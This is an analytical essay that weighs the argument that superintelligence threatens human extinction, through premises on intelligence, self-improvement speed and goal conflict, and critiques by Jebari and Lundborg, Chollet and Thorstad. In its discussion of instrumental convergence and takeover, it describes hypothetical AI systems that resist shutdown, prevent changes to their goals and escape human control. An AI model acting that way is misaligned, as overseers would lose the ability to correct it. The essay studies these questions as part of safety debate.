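# Is superintelligence an existential risk? Intelligence, techne and the pace of machine self-improvement

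## The argument that superintelligence threatens humanity, and its premises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine mind far more capable than any human mind. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building one could kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to shape their own future. Critics reply that the argument relies on a confused idea of intelligence or an unrealistic idea of how fast machines could improve.

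The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two definitions that most of the debate relies on. He defines a superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Even a horrible world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The definition is slightly awkward for AI, since a machine that killed everyone and carried on might itself count as intelligent life from Earth. For this argument, an existential risk therefore has to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

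### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The founding passage is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

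Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge repeated in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, quoted on the Stafforini website, Good had already said that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

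The philosopher David Chalmers gave the reasoning a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent person) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse). He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of inclination, or a deliberate decision to prevent that step. He concludes only that superintelligence will exist. He names the end of the human race among the possible dangers but does not try to prove it in the numbered argument, and his quotation of Good stops just before the words about docility.

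The danger is the main subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks machine intelligence will probably pass the human level without slowing down, like a train passing a small station. He also holds that an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious study even if its probability were only moderately small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a prediction, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's call to take a possibility seriously. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025 in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone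 Dies"* (2025), their thesis is that the builders of superhuman AI lose control of it by default. On the book's companion site, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the title does not express complete certainty.

### The five premises

Put together from these versions, the argument has five premises:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.
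3. Self-improvement makes the passage from human level to superintelligence explosive.
4. An explosion leaves no time to correct mistakes.
5. The machine's goals may conflict with human survival.

Chalmers offers two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Going beyond human intelligence requires what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible in this way, while most software is. An opponent could answer that humans are at or near the limit of possible intelligence, which Chalmers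 considers possible but implausible.

MIRI adds some physical reasons to doubt such a limit. The width of the birth canal constrained the growth of the human brain, whereas a computer's owner can often connect more processors. MIRI also points to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing a human game. This is good evidence that nothing special happens at the human level in Go, but weaker evidence about science or politics, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise against itself at machine speed.

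Gorillas are the usual illustration of the second premise. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom likes to compare humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to extinction. The comparison suggests that a modest difference in brains made an enormous difference in power, though other factors may also have contributed.

Much of the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, defines it as an agent's capacity to optimise the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its preferences. On that definition the second premise is close to a tautology: a more intelligent agent is by definition better at getting what it wants with given resources. MIRI likewise defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic and military ones. The libertarian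 magazine Reason, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls this sort of move a sleight of hand that smuggles the conclusion into the definition. The complaint has force, but the definition does not make the argument invalid; it shifts the burden of proof to the first premise. If intelligence includes power, the second premise needs no further defence, but the first now means that machines can come to surpass people in economic and military power, which no result from Go will establish. If intelligence means only the cognitive capacity of an individual mind, apart from its tools, records and colleagues, the first premise is easier to defend and the second becomes a substantive claim about the world.

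The third premise depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build better ones still. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop speeds up AI progress so much that years of progress fit into months or less. Chalmers also describes a purely mechanical version, the "speed explosion", which goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out endless doubling, as Chalmers notes, but it probably leaves a great deal of room above the human level.

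How long the real passage would take is the question of "takeoff". *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, gives his three speeds:

| Takeoff | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months to years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but he does not rule out a slow one. He derives this view from a simple equation for the growth of intelligence. An important moment in that growth is the "crossover", when the system begins to do most of the work of improving itself.

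Some feedback of this kind already exists, and its effect can be small. In the summary's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is far from an explosion. The feedback matters only if the machine supplies a large share of what goes into its own improvement. The summary's author does not find Bostrom's argument convincing as it stands, and thinks its most doubtful step is the claim that a project would reach that point quickly. Chalmers's version has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

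The fourth premise is that people would have too little time to correct their mistakes during an intelligence explosion. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and then repairing it. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which machines reach the level of an average person and some people stay ahead of them for another fifty years. During those years people could work with the machines as equals, test and reprogram them, and build institutions around them, so there would be little point in planning for it now. An explosion would remove that period. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the point to law and politics as well, where societies would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. People do get to act first, as the description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*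 stresses, and their task is to set starting conditions that let humanity survive the explosion.

Speed alone does not quite establish this premise, because a machine could improve very fast and still stop whenever its operators asked it to. The premise also requires mistakes that the machine would prevent people from correcting, and the fifth premise gives the reason to expect them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the fifth premise with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which does not determine the ends themselves. A brilliant machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it leaves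 open how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The sand-counting machine has a reason to avoid destruction, because it must exist to keep counting, and a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because with different goals it would stop counting. (There are exceptions, such as an agent that alters its goals to make a promise credible.) Soares says in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The dispute over how capable machines can become, and how quickly, is mainly about the first four premises, and both sides can accept the fifth.

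### What falls if a premise fails

The fifth premise contains the word "may", so the conclusion can be no stronger. That is enough to establish an existential risk, but the prediction of Yudkowsky and Soares requires the goals to conflict in nearly every case, and MIRI accordingly asserts that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong ones. A critic can therefore refute the prediction without refuting the risk, which is roughly what a review of their book in Lawfare (December 2025) does. The review finds three questions still open: how hard it is to align an AI system (to make its goals match what people intend), whether a misaligned system would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first question bears on the premise about goals, the second on the premise about power, and the third on the two premises about speed and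 correction.

If machines cannot exceed human intelligence, the argument as stated fails. Chalmers weakens this objection by showing how to argue for an intelligence explosion without any general notion of intelligence. It is enough that some narrower ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and that other abilities improve with it. If the goals of machines are reliably compatible with human survival, then Good's last invention is a benefit, although people may still fight over who owns it. If people can still correct mistakes during an explosion, the outcome depends on whether they notice the mistakes and act.

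If the third premise is false, the argument changes less than either side sometimes assumes. Without an intelligence explosion, it loses its reason for haste. Researchers would have decades of weaker machines to study, and drastic measures now would be harder to justify. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the 2025 book, objects that the book's severe proposals for monitoring computer chips follow from a very specific set of beliefs about AI, and that even mildly different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and policies. But the danger would not necessarily disappear. A machine that becomes superintelligent after sixty years is as capable as one that gets there in a week, and has the same reasons for resisting correction. MIRI's own list of key points has no separate item for speed, and the self-improvement loop appears only as one of several supports for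 the claim that progress will not stop at the human level. Refuting a fast takeoff also does not establish a slow one, since Bostrom's moderate takeoff, over months or years, lies between them and might still be too quick for legislatures.

The third premise depends on the second. To improve an AI system, someone has to obtain chips and electricity, run experiments and wait for the results. If intelligence alone gives little power over such things, it also gives little power to build a more intelligent machine, and both the explosion and the threat become weaker. Chalmers recognises part of this when he writes that the capacities to do science, create weapons and take over the world will explode only to the extent that they correlate with a self-amplifying capacity, and that each such correlation is a substantive question. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg attacked the argument on this point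 in 2018 by distinguishing an individual's intelligence from "techne", the general ability to solve problems, including by means of technological artefacts.

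## Intelligence and techne: what the distinction proves

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use this distinction to question the assumptions behind Bostrom's case. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal Foresight that grew out of a 2017 research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg. In *Guest editorial*, the issue's editors, Häggström and Rhodes (2019), describe the paper as an argument against a very rapid machine takeover. They write that the apocalyptic scenarios in three other papers in the issue, including one by Häggström, may be less likely as a result.

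The argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time.
2. Human techne has improved considerably over the same time.
3. Techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does.
4. If machine techne ever surpasses human techne, the transition will therefore probably be prolonged and not explosive.
5. Human organisations could therefore control AI.

Jebari and Lundborg make all five claims in their abstract, though the word "therefore" in the last one condenses what they call "some constraints" on an intelligence explosion. They conclude that people should work on ways to control AI rather than on strategies that assume control is impossible. Connecting the claims requires two further assumptions, which are this report's reconstruction. The first is that whether a machine could threaten humanity depends on its techne, not its intelligence. The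 second is that machines improve through the human range (the distance between weak and outstanding human performance) at a limited pace, so a wider range takes longer to cross.

### Constant minds, better tools

Distinguishing techne from intelligence is useful, if only because techne is closer to what people fear. An ordinary person in command of a nuclear arsenal can hurt almost everyone, while a brilliant mind cannot hurt anyone if it has no hands, no money and nobody to talk to.

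If both historical premises are true, which is for biologists and historians to judge, they show that intelligence is not enough for techne, since people with minds much like ours once had almost none of our tools. They do not show that extra intelligence would add little, because we cannot learn the effect of changing something from a period in which it stayed constant. A gardener who gives every plant the same light and varies only the fertiliser will find that fertiliser explains the differences in growth, but she will learn nothing about the effect of more light.

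The same history also suggests that techne could explode without an explosion of intelligence, which is awkward for Jebari and Lundborg. If techne can grow enormously while intelligence stays the same, machines need not become more intelligent than people for their techne to surpass human techne. Many machines with ordinary human ability, working quickly and sharing their results, might accumulate tools as human societies did, but faster.

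The claim that techne varies more is difficult to assess, because comparing the spread of two quantities requires a common unit. IQ scores don't provide one, because their spread is a convention. Psychologists fix the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70. Techne has no standard scale. A workable comparison would time people at a single task, first with only their heads and then with whatever tools they own. Someone with a computer multiplies long numbers many millions of times faster than someone without one, which is surely a larger gap than the one between a quick and a slow mental calculator. Examples like this make the claim very plausible, but the ratio will differ from task to task.

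Proponents of an intelligence explosion have the same trouble with units. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes two of them, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea. But he thinks it fair to ask which notion of intelligence could make it true that artificial agents have become thirty-three million times as intelligent in fifty years. That figure is the result of twenty-five doublings, one every two years, which is the historical pace of computer hardware. A faster processor does not by itself make a program more intelligent.

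### How long a wide range takes to cross

Some invented numbers help test the inference from a wide range to a slow transition. Suppose that outstanding people are 4 times as capable as weak ones when tools do not count, and about 1,000 times as capable when tools do. Suppose that machines' ability doubles every six months. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so machines cross the narrow range in 12 months. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so they cross the wide range in about 60 months. In general, if the doubling time is *d* months, machines take *d* × log₂ *R* months to cross a range spanning a factor of *R*.

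If each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before it (6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84), ten doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) months, or about 27. If improvements become harder to find and each doubling takes a fifth longer than the last, ten doublings take about 156 months, or thirteen years.

| Pace of improvement | Months to cross a range of 4x | Months to cross a range of about 1,000x |
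|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 6 months | 12 | 60 |
| Each doubling takes a fifth less time | 10.8 | 27 |
| Each doubling takes a fifth more time | 13.2 | 156 |

So Jebari and Lundborg are right that a wide range lengthens the transition, whatever the pace. But how much longer it takes depends heavily on the pace, which can't be inferred from the human range. If each doubling is shorter than the last, extra width soon makes hardly any difference: a range of about a million takes just under 30 months to cross, only three months more than a range of 1,000. Whether doubling times do shrink is a question for mathematical models. One reason not to assume they do is that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent modelling inspired by economics would suggest, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

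Even at the steady pace in the first row, the transition takes sixty months, or five years, which would be moderate rather than slow on Bostrom's scale. Thorstad calculates that for a thousandfold rise to take twenty years, ability would have to double only every two years. By his figures, intelligence in Bostrom's own model takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to grow a thousandfold, so the remaining 500-fold increase takes less than a year.

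The comparison with Bostrom's scale is loose, because he starts timing at roughly human level, whereas the crossing of the human range ends at the human maximum. The width of the range does not affect what machines do after they leave it. In the second row of the table, the eleventh doubling would take about twenty days, so the wide range would give people 27 months of warning but would only delay the explosion.

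Individuals may be the wrong comparison, because the most capable opponents a hostile machine would face are states, armies and large companies, which command far more techne than any single person. This strengthens the case for a long transition, since a machine could surpass every individual and still be much weaker than a government. But the case is weaker if a government or company gives the machine access to its techne.

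### Borrowed tools and copied skills

The calculation above also assumes that machines start at the bottom of the range and have to work their way up. The main objection to Jebari and Lundborg is that machines don't have to do this. People differ so much in techne partly because each of them has to acquire it separately. A surgeon trains for many years, and her successor has to start again from the beginning. Differences in wealth, schooling and country of birth add to the spread. But a wide spread in tools and training among people doesn't show that a newcomer must acquire them slowly. Adults differ far more in wealth than in height, for example, even though a single bank transfer can make a poor person rich and short adults can't become tall.

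Machines can adopt much of human techne ready-made. A program can run other programs, search a database or order a part from a supplier's website. It can also learn from what people have written down, which includes most of published science. Once one machine has learned a skill, its owner can copy it for only the cost of the hardware to run the copy, which Muehlhauser and Salamon list among the advantages of machines over people. Forethought estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and expects research to speed up greatly once the two are comparable in size. This estimate does not include the laboratories, factories and permits needed to turn thinking into techne, so it cannot by itself refute Jebari and Lundborg.

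A defender of the distinction can reply that the most valuable parts of techne are those that nobody can copy from a file. Much skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone; they needed contact with people who had already built one. Equipment costs money and takes time to make. Institutions such as courts, supply chains and professional bodies work because many people keep to their rules. Trust takes even longer to build, because a bank or a ministry earns it through a record of conduct, which a new machine lacks.

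Tacit skill may be slow to acquire, but a machine that has acquired it by practice can pass it on as easily as any other file, so the delay occurs only once. Equipment and trust cannot be copied along with a program, but a machine can use somebody else's. If a pharmaceutical company lets an AI system plan its experiments, the system immediately gains the use of the company's laboratories, suppliers and reputation. The speed at which machines gain techne therefore depends partly on how readily people give them such access, and commercial competition gives people a reason to do so.

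Vinding makes a related point about machine design in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that a large system of tools already designs machines, with human ingenuity as one component, and gives the chip maker Intel as an example. He therefore thinks it misleading to imagine fast artificial minds replacing slow human minds that now do this work. He is right up to a point. If thinking takes up half the time between one generation of chips and the next, even instantaneous thinking only halves the interval. But that share will differ between kinds of improvement. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, distinguishes three kinds. A software explosion comes from better algorithms, an AI-technology explosion also requires better chips, and a full-stack explosion involves the whole industrial base. The objection that progress depends on equipment is strong against the full-stack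 version and much weaker against the software version, in which AI systems improve AI systems on chips that their owners already have. Even software research needs experiments, though, and these take time on the same chips.

Some sceptics go further and argue that a machine whose advantage lies in its equipment is not superintelligent at all. The essay *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* distinguishes "capability amplification", where a system does what people do but faster, with more memory and in many copies, from a form of cognition that people could not match even with unlimited time. It argues that people who predict superintelligence promise a new form of cognition but describe only amplification. This seems a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it is no reason to feel reassured, because a million tireless copies of a competent strategist could defeat a human army even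 if none of them had a thought that a human strategist could not have had.

### Other definitions of intelligence

Jebari and Lundborg treat tools as separate from intelligence. A year earlier, the AI researcher François Chollet had counted them as part of it in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He held that intelligence is situated, meaning that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Most human intelligence, in his view, lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Improving one brain therefore improves only one part of the system, and the other parts hold it back. Chollet added that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. He thought that if people do build such a thing, it will be the work of a whole civilisation.

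MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) objects that a mind can work well far outside the situation that formed it. Evolution did not prepare the human brain for the Moon, but astronauts could still think there. This is a good answer to the suggestion that intelligence is useless outside its native environment, but a poor one to the point about institutions, since the astronauts reached the Moon with the help of an enormous organisation. Chollet disagrees with Jebari and Lundborg mainly about the word "intelligence". They agree that an individual mind owes most of its power to things outside it, and the objection about borrowed tools applies to both positions.

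The best-known formal definition comes from two other AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. As quoted in *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, they hold that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Each environment brings its own reward, and an agent scores well only if it can pursue many different goals. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

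This definition treats tools as part of the environment and the ability to find and make them as part of the agent. In a world where telescopes bring reward, an agent that would eventually build one scores higher than an agent that would not. Intelligence in this sense is partly the capacity to acquire techne, and the difference between intelligence and techne is largely a matter of time and opportunity. Jebari and Lundborg can accept this, because their argument is about time.

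The measure also limits scores to at most 1, because its weights add up to no more than 1. An agent that scored 0.3 could therefore double its score only once. Anyone who describes intelligence as doubling again and again must mean another quantity, such as computing speed or the number of tasks a machine can perform.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by copies of human minds, running on a computer that becomes faster. If everything inside speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks and neighbours speed up with them. Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened at all if neither they nor people outside experience one. For techne, the comparison with the outside world is what matters. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can finish a proof a thousand times sooner, but it must wait as long as a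 person would for a chemical reaction, though it can think more in the meantime. The speed explosion that Chalmers describes would therefore raise techne much more for some tasks than for others.

Chollet later proposed a definition of intelligence, cited by Thorstad, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. On this definition, a person who plays passable chess after ten games shows more intelligence than a program that needs ten million games to become champion. This separates intelligence from performance even more sharply than the distinction between intelligence and techne. Sceptics could not show that machines are harmless by showing that they are unintelligent in Chollet's sense, because an inefficient learner with enough data and computing power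 can still become more skilled than any person.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2019), Jebari and Lundborg depart from their earlier definition of intelligence and define it as "the ability to change the world in order to attain one's goals", which is much nearer to what they had called techne. They use this definition to separate intelligence from agency. They argue that the game-playing program AlphaZero is superintelligent about chess positions, but its desires concern only the board, and new desires can only come from existing ones. A specialised machine therefore cannot turn itself into a general agent simply by getting better at what it does. They again conclude that people can realistically monitor and guide the development of AI.

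This second argument does not support the first, and it has its own weakness. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* traces the new definition to a misquotation: Legg and Hutter wrote about achieving goals in general, but the new definition refers to an agent achieving its own goals. Under that definition, the reply points out, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would be superintelligent. The reply also observes that a program trained to play the computer game StarCraft begins with no desires and acquires one because training changes it from outside. If training can do that for one game, sufficiently varied training might produce a general agent without anyone intending it. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* discusses the possibility that makers could mistake a general agent for a specialised one and considers this unlikely, but leaves the full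 argument for another occasion.

### Two more charges of equivocation

Equivocation is using one word in two senses and drawing a conclusion that holds only if the senses are the same. Jebari and Lundborg in effect argue that it is equivocation to infer "more powerful" from "more intelligent" without a further premise. Other philosophers have found the same fault elsewhere in the argument for existential risk.

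Chalmers assumes that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, and supports this with the example of Alan Turing, who described the general-purpose computer in 1936. He remarks that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can make a very large difference to the result, since Turing designs a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example compares people by their ability to design, so it doesn't show how much extra intelligence it takes to design better. Turing's advantage in design might have required a great advantage in intelligence, or have depended on much besides intelligence.

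The history of the computer supports the objection. Turing worked on a problem that other mathematicians had already made precise, and Alonzo Church published an equivalent answer in the same year. Building working computers then required teams of engineers and 1940s electronics. An average person without a mathematical education lacked Turing's techne as well as his intelligence, so the example cannot show how much of the difference between them was due to intelligence alone.

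Chalmers can fall back on the version of his argument in which the ability to design AI systems grows, rather than general intelligence. This version avoids the charge of equivocation, but it loses the support of the Turing example, because Turing's computer could not design anything. It also depends on whether a machine somewhat better at designing AI systems can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much, which only evidence about AI research can settle. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change the capabilities of AI systems in a short time and in ways that matter for safety.

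In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to combining the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control with the orthogonality thesis. They distinguish general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, from instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. They argue that the superintelligence claim requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, because a generally intelligent being can also think about whether its goals are worth having. The combined argument is therefore invalid if the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, and if they use it in the same sense, they hold, at least one of the claims is false.

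The dilemma depends on breadth and reflection going together. Legg and Hutter's measure shows that they can be defined separately. An agent with a high score is competent across an immense range of environments, but it takes the goal in each as given and need not ask whether that goal is good. Müller and Cannon could answer that such an agent is not generally intelligent in the human sense, and they might well be right about what the term means. Even so, a machine able to plan, persuade, do science and acquire resources would have the techne to threaten people whether or not it could examine its own purposes.

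The ability to reflect on its goals also does not guarantee that a machine would change them. Bostrom's sand-counting machine might understand every argument against counting sand and still have no motivation to stop, because only the count motivates it. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need to add the claim that sufficiently good reasoning about goals motivates any reasoner to adopt better ones. Philosophers have disputed that claim about human beings for centuries.

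## What human evolution and history show

Jebari and Lundborg's two historical premises, that human intelligence has barely changed and that human techne has grown enormously, are roughly right for the last 300,000 years. The steep rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century fits the first premise less well. The premises also don't cover the older change that separated humans from other apes, and proponents of an intelligence explosion rely on that change more than on anything in recorded history.

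### Brains, tools and test scores

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), reconstructed ancient brains from the insides of fossil skulls. The oldest known members of our species, who lived in Morocco about 300,000 years ago, already had brains within today's size range. Brain shape kept changing and reached its modern, rounder form sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

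Nearly everything we call advanced techne is younger than that. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) estimate that the main migration out of Africa took place 50,000 or 60,000 years ago, that humans reached the Arctic Ocean about 30,000 years ago, and that they occupied almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000 years ago. Human brains are not known to have grown larger during any of these changes.

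Brain size is a crude guide to ability, though, and genes may have changed in ways that cannot be seen in skulls. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (Akbari et al., 2024) reports signs that selection in western Eurasia over roughly the last 10,000 years favoured gene variants that today go with higher test scores and longer schooling. The paper adds that nobody knows what effect those variants had on people who never sat a test or went to school. "Nearly constant" is therefore a reasonable summary of the biology, but not an established fact.

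The rise in test scores, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, is too fast for genes to explain. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples of almost four million people in 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 29 points over the period, which is nearly two standard deviations. Taken literally, this means the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

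Flynn thought that conclusion absurd. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) he argued that people had learned to think in the abstract categories that the tests reward. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the expected answer is that both are mammals. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) partly supports him. It compared generations on five tests and found that the gains could not simply be increases in the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) studied Norway, where scores first rose and then fell, and found both trends among brothers from the same families. This points to schooling, health or some other feature of the environment as the cause.

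The Flynn effect weakens the view that intelligence stays flat while techne rises independently. Schools are part of techne, and if they make people better at abstract reasoning even without their tools, then techne raises intelligence, at least in part. This doesn't refute Jebari and Lundborg, since techne had been growing for thousands of years before mass schooling.

### Toddlers and apes

Human brains have changed so little since our species appeared that its history cannot show how much difference a better brain makes. A comparison with apes could in principle show this, because human brains are about three times as large. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking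 a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The others were social, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
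| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else. They also mention that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children beat both ape species on the three causality tasks that did not involve handling a tool.

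The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while a child of two and a half has years of brain growth ahead. The experiment is good evidence about which human advantage appears first, but it doesn't show that an adult who grew up without culture would reason about the physical world only as well as a chimpanzee. Skill at reading others is also not sufficient for techne, because domestic dogs build nothing even though, as Herrmann and colleagues note, they outperform chimpanzees on social tasks.

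### Knowledge that nobody could rebuild alone

Boyd and colleagues think people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult habitat. Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the North West Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

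The comparison is imperfect because Franklin's expedition had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's had only seven. But even a small party would have struggled to invent the Inuit bow, which the Inuit strengthened with a web of sinew because they had only driftwood, horn and antler to work with.

Not every improvement needs an inventor who understands it, either. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak in imitation of a ship's rudder, hoping to keep the boat steady enough to fire a gun. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline. The plates steadied the boat there, and fifty years of small changes turned them into the modern kayak keel.

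In 2019 Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues studied this process in the laboratory for *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to speed up a wheel rolling down a track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each had five attempts and passed the last two settings on to the next person. According to the University of Exeter's *Wheel engineering*, there were 14 chains of five French students, and the wheels became faster along the chains. The researchers also tested understanding by showing students pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster. The last students in each chain understood the key concepts no better than the first.

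Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, and their speed again had little connection with scores on the paired-wheels test. The researchers also graded the explanations that participants wrote for their successors, from 0 to 4. These grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better explanations went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues therefore think the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. But everyone except the first person in a chain had read the previous person's explanation, so some of the better theories may have been inherited, like the better wheels.

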